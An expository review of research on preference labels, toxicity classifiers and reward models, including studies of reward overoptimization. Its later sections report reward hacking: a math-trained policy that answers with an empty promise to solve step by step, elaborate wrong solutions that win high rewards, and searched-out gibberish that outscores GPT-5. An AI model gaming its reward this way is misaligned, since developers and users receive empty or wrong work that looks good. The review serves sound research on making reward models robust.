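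*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some ratings don't express a preference. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 for harm, and a reworded version of it 0. When the same person rated two very similar items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in one dataset and 36% in another.

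The less consistent raters also tended to be more lenient, so averaging over many ratings would not remove their effect as it would largely remove random noise. The less consistent half gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and leniency may come from the scale, since someone who rates everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering out inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

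### From noisy labels to exaggerated habits

Reward models have a learning gap too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked at a sample of training pairs for four reward models. When just one answer in a pair used jargon, the label favoured that answer only 54.4% of the time. The team then created pairs of answers that differed mainly in their use of jargon and asked three people to judge each pair. The reward models disagreed with the majority more than half the time, usually by favouring the answer with more jargon when most of the people preferred the other.

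This resembles the dialect case, where a network exaggerated an association in its labels, but it doesn't happen with every feature. The labels were skewed much more strongly towards lists, favouring answers with them 65.5% of the time. Yet the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of the list pairs, because the people in the test liked lists too.

Noisy labels can also cause learning errors. When Liu and colleagues mixed pairs that expressed opposite preferences while developing Skywork-Reward-V2, their reward models tended to rely on superficial cues such as formatting. If the substance of an answer doesn't consistently predict the label, a small but steady preference for tidy formatting becomes relatively more useful for predicting it. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models' scores also hide disagreement among raters. When most raters had called a pair a tie, an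 earlier Skywork model still gave the higher-scoring answer an average 76% chance of winning, compared with 84% when people agreed on a winner.

The labels explain many of the errors that made toxicity classifiers notorious, but those classifiers aren't a special case, because reward models also learn from disputed labels and can also exaggerate patterns in them. A reward model is unlikely to penalize the word "gay" as the early classifiers did, and its developers may have better raters and far more varied examples. These are good reasons to expect it to avoid the same mistakes, but weaker reasons to expect it to avoid comparable ones.

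The objection fails for attacks such as joining up words or adding "love", because the raters had done nothing wrong. More training examples helped against some of these attacks. After Gröndahl and colleagues added altered comments to the training data, the LSTM's score on tweets with extra words rose from 0.27 to 0.68, close to its original 0.70. But the added examples barely helped the word-based models when the attacker removed all the spaces, because each comment then became a single word they had never seen.

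## Do larger pretrained models make the same mistakes?

The two BERT models in the HateCheck study were pretrained, yet both still flagged nearly nine in ten sentences that rejected a hateful statement. At BERT's size, about 110 million parameters, pretraining alone did not stop them from following keywords. But some language models now in common use are more than 600 times as large, so a fairer test of the objection is to give those models the same sentences.

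### HateCheck in 2026

Wang and Song did this in September 2026 with four commercial language models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They didn't train the models on any labelled examples. In the prompt, they named the quality to judge and asked for a label, a confidence and a short reason.

Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.953 to 0.966, far above Perspective's 0.69. A model that scored 0.953 wrongly flagged at most about 110 of HateCheck's 1,165 harmless cases, even if it caught every hateful one. Perspective wrongly flagged about 600. Errors on quoted hate also fell. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 cases that quote hate in order to condemn it, so it got 84% right, compared with 16% to 33% for Perspective and the BERT models.

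All four models gave the same wrong answer in 26 cases, compared with about three if their errors had been independent. In 24 of the 26, the text, such as "You are human garbage," abused an individual or a target that isn't a protected group. Most of the shared mistakes therefore came from the models using a broader definition of hate speech than HateCheck's, not from keyword errors.

Wang and Song also tested the models on the original and edited versions of Kaushik and colleagues' film reviews, and found balanced accuracies of 91.7% to 94.8%. BERT had reached 95.1% accuracy on the edited reviews after training on both versions, so a small model trained on suitable examples did about as well as the large models did without them.

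### The same sentence about a different group

HateCheck has 421 sentence templates that appear in identical form for all seven groups, and 325 of them are hateful. For each hateful template, Wang and Song counted 1 if a model missed the version about women and 0 if it didn't, then subtracted the share of the other six versions it missed. The average of these differences is the model's excess miss rate for women. The versions of a template differ only in the name of the group, so harder sentences can't explain the excess.

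Hy4 missed 32 hateful statements about women, or about 10%, compared with roughly 1.5% for the other groups, an excess of 8.3 percentage points. The excess for women was 4.4 points for DeepSeek, 1.6 for GLM and 0.6 for MiniMax, though MiniMax's could be chance.

The models' stated reasons differed consistently by target group. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but classed the same sentence about trans people as hate towards a group. Wang and Song found this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women but caught others, and in 9 of 16 such templates for DeepSeek. As they acknowledge, a language model's explanation needn't match what produced its answer, so these explanations are better evidence of a double standard than of its cause.

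They then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex among the protected characteristics, to the prompt. The excess fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek. Neither change was statistically significant, and the excess stayed clearly above zero for both models. The definition may still have helped a little, since the data are compatible with a fall of up to about four points in either model.

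The definition had a clearer effect on results for immigrants. It doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess miss rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The model now passed 13 statements it had previously caught, on the grounds that immigrants weren't on the list. So Hy4 could apply the definition strictly enough to exclude immigrants, yet it still treated hostility to women as a private matter.

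Wang and Song present the gap for women as a holdover from the older classifiers. But one BERT model's 34.9% accuracy on cases about women can't be compared with the 8.3 points, because the accuracy figure covers both hateful and harmless statements and the 8.3 points cover only hateful ones. The models can be compared by their accuracy on the same cases. Even if Hy4 had misjudged all 96 harmless statements about women, it would have been right on about 70% of the 421 cases. Hy4 is biased in the same direction as the older model but makes far fewer mistakes about women.

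### Too many changes at once

This comparison can't show that size fixed the mistakes. The 2026 models are larger than the BERT models, but they also had more pretraining, were trained to follow instructions, and had not been narrowly fine-tuned, meaning trained further on one task's labels. The BERT models learned what counts as hate from a lopsided set of tweets, and a much larger model trained on those tweets might have learned some of the same mistakes.

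HateCheck and the edited reviews had also been public for years, so the sentences and their labels may have been in the newer models' training data, which could have inflated the high scores. Memorization is a poor explanation for the gap, though, because a model that had memorized the answers should have gotten the ones about women right too. All four models come from Chinese companies, and other models may behave differently.

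### Changing only the model

Controlled studies keep the task and the labelled data fixed and vary the model. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) trained several models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, it usually did when the two sentences shared many words. The study then tested the models on HANS, a set of cases built to break this rule. For example, "The manager saw the tourists" doesn't follow from "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists", even though the second sentence contains all the words of the first.

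They did the same for paraphrases, using PAWS, a test in which two questions contain the same words in a different order and mean different things. RoBERTa was pretrained on about ten times as much text as BERT.

| Model | Ordinary test, first task | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT design without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT, base size | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT, large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
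| RoBERTa, base size | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa, large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

Both pretraining and size helped a great deal on HANS and hardly at all on PAWS. Tu and colleagues traced the gain on HANS to rare counterexamples. Of the 393,000 training pairs, 727 had a second sentence that used only words from the first but didn't follow from it. Only the pretrained models could learn from so few. When the team deleted a small fraction of the training data, starting with the counterexamples that had the most word overlap, most of the pretrained models fell to about chance on HANS. Deleting the same number of random examples did no harm.

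Models seem to need more counterexamples for PAWS because its sentences are longer and their differences subtler. When trained directly on about 12,000 examples of each kind, all the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. So pretraining made the models better at using exceptions in the data, but didn't make up for missing ones.

This matters for toxicity, where harmless uses of identity words are the exceptions. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) compared BERT and RoBERTa, both at base size, on sentence pairs and on about 269,000 online comments. A language model suggested surface patterns that might correlate with a label, and the researchers kept those that did. They then had another language model edit the patterns out of the texts while preserving the meaning, and checked whether the classifier's output changed.

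On the sentence pairs, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa also scored 74.5% on HANS, against 52.4% for BERT. But on the comments, both models relied on all ten patterns, six of which contained words for identity groups. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so the experiment can't measure how much each one contributed.

Ravuru and Srivastava sorted the comments into 16 groups by which of eight identities they mentioned and whether they were toxic. BERT was right on 92.6% of comments overall but on only 59.0% in its worst group. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on ten times as much text, did slightly worse in its worst group, at 55.7%. The extra text had weakened the word-overlap shortcut but not the link between identity and toxicity.

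One possible reason is that general text contains plenty of evidence that sentences with the same words can mean different things, but also a lot of abuse about the groups in question. The study doesn't test this, but it does show that the models had the information to do better. Freezing the rest of each network and retraining only its final layer on balanced data raised accuracy in the worst group to about 72% for both models. BERT's overall accuracy fell by less than two points. Training on the skewed comments had apparently made the final layer give identity words too much weight.

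The same method found no shortcut that BERT relied on in film reviews. This fits BERT's small drop in performance on Kaushik and colleagues' edited reviews, but Ravuru and Srivastava could test only 13 patterns across two datasets, with one training run each.

### More parameters don't reliably help

Other studies plant a shortcut in the training data, which makes it easier to see which models rely on it. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) reports that fine-tuned versions of Llama, Meta's openly available language model, lost less accuracy than BERT when the shortcut stopped working, but all of them still used it. The 13-billion-parameter version did worse than the 7-billion-parameter one on restaurant and shop reviews where the planted shortcut was a difference in writing style.

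Results are also mixed at 70 billion parameters. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) trained Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which 10% or 90% of the examples contained a misleading pattern. On one instruction-following task at the 90% level, the largest model scored highest under one training method (38% against 36% for the smallest) and lowest under another (31% against 34%). Under a third method, the smallest model scored highest.

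A model that is prompted rather than fine-tuned can still learn shortcuts from examples in its prompt. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) added a meaningless cue to these examples, such as the word "movie" at the end of reviews with one label. Accuracy on sentiment then dropped sharply when the cue appeared in reviews with the opposite label, and it dropped more in larger models. The paper tested GPT-2 and other models of that period, so the trend may not hold today. Wang and Song's prompts contained no examples, so they avoided this risk.

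Resistance to deliberate attacks follows a similar pattern. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) found that larger fine-tuned classifiers were much harder to fool on film reviews but not reliably harder on spam. In toxicity detection, *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) found word substitutions that fooled both BERT and RoBERTa, though fewer attempts succeeded against RoBERTa when both were trained on the same comments.

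### A small trained model against large prompted ones

*Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) found that large language models did not beat small classifiers on new labelled text. They should have if they understood toxicity much better. Six trained students labelled about 11,500 texts, some written by people and some by GPT-3. The researchers fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on most of these texts, then compared these classifiers with prompted language models on the 982 test texts. Precision is the share of a model's flags that were right.

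| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| o4-mini | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Perspective | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

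RoBERTa's lead over o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, is about ten texts, which could easily be chance. RoBERTa also had an advantage unrelated to understanding, because it had trained on labels from the same six students who labelled the test and could learn their threshold for flagging a text. The prompted models flagged more texts than the students did, which may only mean that they used a lower threshold. Asking four of the language models to reason step by step didn't make any of them more accurate.

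So the result doesn't show that RoBERTa has learned the concept of toxicity as well as a model hundreds of times its size. *xList-Hate* (2026), summarizing earlier research, notes that prompted models seem to depend less on a single dataset's labelling conventions than fine-tuned models do.

Atil and colleagues also found that accuracy ranged from 41% to 100% depending on which group a text was about. Some groups had fewer than ten test texts, and one had only two, so the extremes are unreliable. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

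### When the embeddings change and the text doesn't

Developers can also get a cheap toxicity classifier by training a small model on a language model's embeddings, but those embeddings still partly reflect wording. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares a sentence with a paraphrase and with a third sentence that shares most of its words but means something else. In Llama and Gemma models, the third sentence's embedding was often closer to the original's than the paraphrase's was. Training the models to follow instructions reduced the problem, mainly in the later layers, but didn't remove it. Models built to compare meanings did almost perfectly when a name had changed, but struggled when the change was to a colour or to who did what to whom.

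Distance is a crude test, though, because a classifier trained on embeddings can learn which numbers matter for its task and ignore the rest.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied a different weakness of such classifiers. They trained one on embeddings that small Qwen models produced from online comments, and it reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90. When they added random noise to the test embeddings, the AUC fell to about 0.50, no better than guessing. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so a developer who monitored confidence might not have noticed the failure.

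The comments themselves were unchanged. The noise was meant to imitate an update to the language model, after which the same text produces different embeddings and the old classifier misclassifies them. A troll can't cause this by editing a comment, because editing can produce only embeddings that correspond to some text, and a noisy embedding may not. The remedy also differs, since developers can retrain the classifier whenever they update the language model, as Sahoo and colleagues recommend. A reward model would have this problem only if someone replaced its underlying language model and kept the old scoring layer.

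The shift was also much larger than the one degree that the paper describes. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6. The embedding has a length of 1, so the noise turns it by about 31 degrees. The paper reports a similar collapse when every embedding moved slightly in one fixed direction. This is hard to explain, because such a shift adds nearly the same amount to every score, and AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings in other ways. Their experiment is a good reason to check a classifier after an update, but it is almost no evidence about whether a search over texts would defeat the classifier.

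### Which errors shrink

Errors fell most where ordinary text provides many counterexamples. Such text is full of sentences in which "not" reverses a meaning or a writer quotes an insult to object to it, and current models seldom fail on these in HateCheck. The controlled studies suggest that pretraining accounts for some of the improvement, and that size helps in some tasks.

Errors that come from a skewed set of examples have been harder to fix. Despite more pretraining, RoBERTa still linked identity to toxicity when the comments it was trained on did. Even models without that narrow training can judge statements about women by a different standard. A larger model may need fewer counterexamples to unlearn a shortcut, but its training data still has to include some.

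Preference data also has skews. Ravuru and Srivastava found that length and formatting correlated with the labels in several categories of RewardBench 2, a set of comparisons for testing reward models. They didn't test whether any reward model relied on these patterns.

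## Do pretrained reward models break under optimization?

How much a reward model's mistakes matter depends on how strongly training optimizes for its scores. To measure this, researchers need to know the true quality of many thousands of optimized answers, and paying people to judge them all would be expensive.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labels by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model chose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and they used 90,000 of its choices to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a chatbot's answers for a proxy's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

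They used reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. They measured how far each method had moved from the original chatbot with the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each has become. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

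With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, although the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL, the researchers fitted these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

A larger α makes quality rise faster at the start, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner. The team chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then predicted the results for searches of up to 60,000.

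The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, quality is highest when the chatbot chooses from about 1,400 answers. If β falls to 0.15, the best number rises to about 180,000. A moderately better reward model can therefore allow a much larger search before quality starts to fall.

### Larger reward models held up better

Larger proxies trained on the same data had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores. More data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

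Later papers disagree about this result. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) write that overoptimization gets worse as reward models and their training data grow, the reverse of what Gao and colleagues found. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) are closer to Gao and colleagues, writing that larger reward models delay the decline without preventing it.

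Gao and colleagues also tested a chatbot with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion. It gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. This is mildly reassuring about more capable chatbots, but they tested only two sizes and warned that the curves might not hold for a system that can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

The gold model belonged to the same family of language models as the proxies. If all of them scored some kind of answer too highly, the experiment could not detect the error. People judging the answers might have seen quality fall sooner.

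### How much searching the data can support

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and looked for a rule linking the amount of data to the amount of useful search.

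They proved a limit for an idealized case in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution. The average gain over the original chatbot can't exceed

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the allowed KL, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the amount of data sets the limit, and further searching can't raise it. Since the KL of best-of-n grows like ln n, ten times as much data supports choosing from at most about ten times as many answers.

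The extra quality is modest. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%. The experiments fitted this pattern well. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish.

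The theorem explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. In its ideal case, each answer's proxy score is the best estimate of that answer's quality given the data, so unfamiliar answers get cautious scores and extra searching doesn't lower quality on average. The falling gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that real reward models are overconfident about unfamiliar answers.

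### Do reward models have keyword weights?

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors directly. They had ten public reward models score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored about 128,000 or 256,000 answers, including word fragments and bits of computer code.

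The top answers were sensible. One model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to "love" and "wonder", and another from the same developer, built on Meta's Llama, gave its highest score to "freedom". When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, words with negative meanings tended to score higher. A bag-of-words model that gave each word a fixed weight would rank the answers the same way for both questions, so the reward models' scores must depend on the question.

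The reward models still resemble toxicity classifiers in some ways. The Llama model gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score, just above a fragment of code. That score alone doesn't prove bias, because the name of any group is an odd answer to the question. But when the researchers searched for the Gemma model's lowest-scoring short strings, they found "Jews" among the answers for both the greatest thing and the worst thing. The model seemed to penalize the mention of the group regardless of which question was used.

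A comparison with human preferences supports the same conclusion. Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with one based on 1.8 million choices from a website where visitors pick the better of two items, which can be things, people or ideas. "Black people" came about 203rd out of some 7,500 items in the visitors' ranking, but averaged 6,591st in the models' rankings. The visitors weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures as well as words, but neither fact seems likely to explain such a large gap. The researchers suspect that these groups appear in preference data mostly in answers that raters rejected. They didn't test this explanation, but if it's right, the cause is the same kind of imbalance that led early toxicity classifiers to penalize the word "gay".

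Scores also depended on word frequency and formatting, which have little to do with values. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. This effect remained after the team accounted for how positive the words were, but it was clear in only two to eight of the ten models, depending on the question. On the Gemma model, "LOVE" scored about 4.6 in plain text and 9.0 when marked as bold with a pair of asterisks on each side.

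The reward models also ranked the website's items differently from one another. On average, two models ordered about 78% of pairs the same way, while a model matched the human ranking on about 65%. (These shares come from average rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.29, ignoring ties.) Chatbots trained with different reward models could therefore behave noticeably differently, even if both reward models had good test results.

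### Values left over from pretraining

Some of these differences come from pretraining. A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), compared how the ten models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "friends". Across 27 positive versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked the achievement words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked the relationship words higher. The underlying language models already differed in the same way before any preference training.

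To check whether the preference data caused the gap, the researchers trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed during training. It remained with 13,000 to 77,000 comparisons and largely closed with about 106,000. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000 comparisons. A pair of public Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000, though their developers had used a training method designed to preserve more of the original language model.

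This complicates the argument that pretraining makes reward models safer than toxicity classifiers. A reward model inherits biases from pretraining along with knowledge, and the preference data has to override them. A bias toward "freedom" over "love" is fairly harmless, but worse ones could persist in the same way wherever the preference data is sparse.

### Convincing answers with a flaw

Reward models normally score whole paragraphs, so one-word answers are an unusual test for them. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more realistic test, RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs of one good answer and one with a deliberate flaw. For 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, two New York attorneys prepared the good answers, and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote them to add the flaw. Law students then reviewed these pairs. The other 419 came from an existing general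 benchmark.

The team tested eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on 967 of the pairs. Overall, the models preferred the good answer 68% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The averages below weight the eight models equally.

| Flaw in the bad answer | Average preference for the good answer | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Fake or unsupported authority | 75% | 55%, 90% |
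| Missing or reversed reasoning | 79% | 66%, 89% |
| Flattering the user or dropping caveats | 77% | 63%, 86% |
| Answering a different question | 67% | 47%, 92% |
| Polished style that hides errors | 80% | 72%, 88% |

The averages obscure some severe failures. One 3-billion-parameter model scored the good answer higher in 99% of the pairs for one kind of flattery, but in only 21% of the pairs where the bad answer had lost its caveats. Removing "this may depend on your state" from legal advice makes it sound more confident, and the model apparently gave higher scores to answers that sounded confident.

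Within one family of models, the score rose from 70% at 1.8 billion parameters to 80% at 20 billion. But a 3-billion-parameter model from another developer reached 83%, so the training data and methods probably mattered at least as much as size.

The benchmark provides little evidence about the effect of length, because the flawed legal answers were on average only 1% longer than the good ones. Length may still be a problem, since Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimized chatbots write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

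Nobody chose these flawed answers for their scores, but training would reinforce the kinds of flaws that the reward model most often scores too highly. If dropping caveats usually raises the score, a chatbot that tries answers with and without caveats will learn to drop them, even if the reward model judges most other answers well.

### Training against a maths grader

Tiwari and colleagues tested how ordinary training affects a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They used public models for mathematics: Skywork with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and Qwen with 7 billion.

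Changes in style had little effect on the 7-billion-parameter models' scores. Rewording a solution or making it wordier changed them by 0.03 or less on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Errors had larger but less consistent effects. Changing the numbers in a question but leaving the solution alone lowered the average score by 0.85 for Qwen and 0.45 for Skywork. Pairing a solution with an unrelated question lowered it by only 0.32 for Qwen and 0.20 for Skywork. Adding an unfounded assumption to the reasoning lowered it by 0.78 for Qwen but only 0.15 for Skywork.

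The team then searched for meaningless strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Adding 100 tokens to eight solutions that the search hadn't used raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92. The same search raised the larger Skywork model's score only from 0.32 to 0.38. Qwen's score fell from 0.29 to 0.25, so it looked robust on this test.

Qwen failed completely under reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a small language model on problems from a hard American mathematics contest, using Qwen's score as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and the share of correct answers fell to zero. The language model had learned to reply to every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. Qwen scored this reply highly because its developers had trained it to find the first mistake in a solution,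 and the reply contained no mathematics to check.

Training against the smaller Skywork model failed in a different way. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 while accuracy never passed 4%. The solutions became elaborate and stayed wrong. To see how much of the gain came from style, the researchers reworded solutions to new problems while keeping the mathematics the same:

| Solutions | Average reward |
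|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest can't have come mainly from better mathematics, because almost all the answers were still wrong. In the earlier test, rewording had hardly affected the scores of ordinary solutions, though that test used the larger Skywork model. A scorer can be insensitive to style on normal text and still reward the particular style that emerges during training.

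The set-up made failure likely. The language model had only 1.5 billion parameters and could solve almost none of the problems, so training had very few correct solutions to reinforce. A stronger model might have raised its score by getting more answers right. Tiwari and colleagues also recommend an obvious remedy for Qwen's failure, which is to check the final answer as well as the steps.

### Nonsense that outscores GPT-5

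Zhang and colleagues trained language models to find text that would score highly on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had ranked first on the RewardBench 2 test of reward models. They removed nearly every limit on the search: a great many attempts could be scored, there was no penalty for leaving normal text, and the output didn't have to be language. The search found strings of code fragments, punctuation and words from several languages, repeated over and over.

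| Text | Average score | Share that beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | n/a |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Nonsense from the first search | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Nonsense from the second search | 43.8 | 100% |

Under the standard formula for turning scores into predicted choices, the gap between 43.8 and 17.5 implies odds of more than 200 billion to one that a person would prefer the nonsense. The researchers got similar results on a Qwen-based version of the reward model, where the two searches beat GPT-5's answers 97.9% and 92.9% of the time.

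Random tokens scored badly, so the reward model overrates particular patterns that are very rare among random strings, rather than gibberish in general. In the first search, the average score was above 30 for the full text and about 7 with the last eighth removed. Nobody would find such a pattern by sampling a few thousand ordinary answers, which is how a model with this flaw could come first in a benchmark.

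These results show that a large pretrained reward model with 26 million training comparisons can fail as badly as a small toxicity classifier when the search is unconstrained. So small size and poor labels can't be the only reasons learned scorers fail.

### Why ordinary training may miss the nonsense

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only answers that the chatbot writes. A chatbot that already gives good answers might score about 17 on this reward model. If it began to write gibberish, it would probably score well below zero, as random tokens did, and training would push it back towards normal answers. It would have to get past these low scores to reach the high-scoring nonsense. Zhang and colleagues' search didn't face this obstacle because it began with nonsense, which averaged −18 at the start of the second search, so every improvement led towards nonsense that scored higher.

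The failures on mathematics were easier for optimization to reach, because a solution can become slightly more elaborate or slightly emptier and gain a little reward at each step, without ever passing through text that scores badly. These exploits are the more pressing danger for a developer who uses a reward model in training. Extreme nonsense matters more when someone deliberately attacks the reward model, or when a future training method explores much more widely.

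A KL penalty also makes it harder for training to produce the nonsense. Suppose the original chatbot would give each token of a 2,000-token string a probability of 1 in 1,000. A chatbot that always wrote that string would have a KL of about 13,800 (2,000 × ln 1,000) from the original. At 0.01 points per unit of KL, the penalty would be 138 points, far more than the 26 points the nonsense gains over GPT-5's answers.

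This protection could fail, however, because the strings are repetitive and language models are good at predicting repetition. If the original chatbot gave each token an average probability of one half, the same penalty would subtract only about 14 points, too little to outweigh the reward for writing nonsense. These probabilities are invented, and Zhang and colleagues ran their attack with the penalty switched off, so their experiment doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

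### What a penalty for straying can do

The measured benefit of the KL penalty is smaller than its popularity might suggest. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score at any given KL stayed the same. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller KL, much like stopping early, which is useful if training settles near the peak gold score. The researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

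They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method can't be used to set a safe limit for the other.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, show why some limit is necessary even when a proxy looks good. They assume that the proxy has a known correlation r with true quality on the behaviour of a reference system, such as the original chatbot. The proxy can be wrong in any way that this correlation permits. They then calculate the worst possible outcome for a new system:

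worst-case change in quality = r × A − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − A²)

A is the new system's average proxy score, measured in standard deviations above the reference system's average. Like the KL divergence, χ² measures how much the new system's behaviour differs from the reference system's, but it grows faster when a system concentrates on rare behaviour.

Suppose proxy scores follow a normal distribution and the new system keeps only the original chatbot's highest-scoring answers. The formula then gives these worst cases, in standard deviations of true quality:

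| Answers kept | A | χ² | Worst case if r = 0.7 | Worst case if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 0.80 | 1 | +0.13 | +0.46 |
| Best tenth | 1.75 | 9 | −0.51 | +0.52 |
| Best hundredth | 2.67 | 99 | −5.0 | −1.8 |

With a correlation of 0.7, keeping the best half is sure to help, but keeping the best tenth could do harm. A better proxy makes a harder search safe, but only up to a limit. These are worst cases, and ordinary errors would do much less damage. In the selection model with purely random errors, more searching always helped once the correlation reached about 0.7. The correlation gives no guarantee about behaviour that the reference system never shows.

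Liu, Sun and Zheng train systems to do as well as possible in this worst case. In five test environments, their systems had better worst-case results than systems trained with an earlier penalty for straying. Developers must still choose a value for r, and setting it too high makes the penalty too weak.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. Developers can average the scores or, more cautiously, use the lowest. Either method helps when the models make different mistakes. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models cuts the variance to 0.6. Adding more models can't cut it below 0.5, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

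Christian and colleagues' results suggest that the errors specific to each reward model and the errors shared across models are both large. The ten models often ranked things differently, and averaging would smooth out those differences. But enough of them ranked "Black people" low to pull down the average across all ten, so combining those models wouldn't remove the problem. Reward models built on the same language model are also likely to share its biases, so an ensemble should benefit more from combining different base models.

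Aouad and colleagues cite two studies, from 2023 and 2024, which found that ensembles reduce overoptimization. According to the title of one, ensembles "do not eliminate reward hacking". Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining Skywork and Qwen because the two fail in different ways. A reply with no mathematics scored well on Qwen but might score poorly on Skywork, which is meant to estimate a solution's chance of success. Tiwari and colleagues haven't tested the combination, and a search against both models might find something that both overrate.

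### Training on known failures

Zhang and colleagues propose adversarial training on the nonsense their search found, but haven't tried it. Fixing the errors on those examples would probably be easy, since anyone can label them. It is harder to know whether a new search would then find different nonsense.

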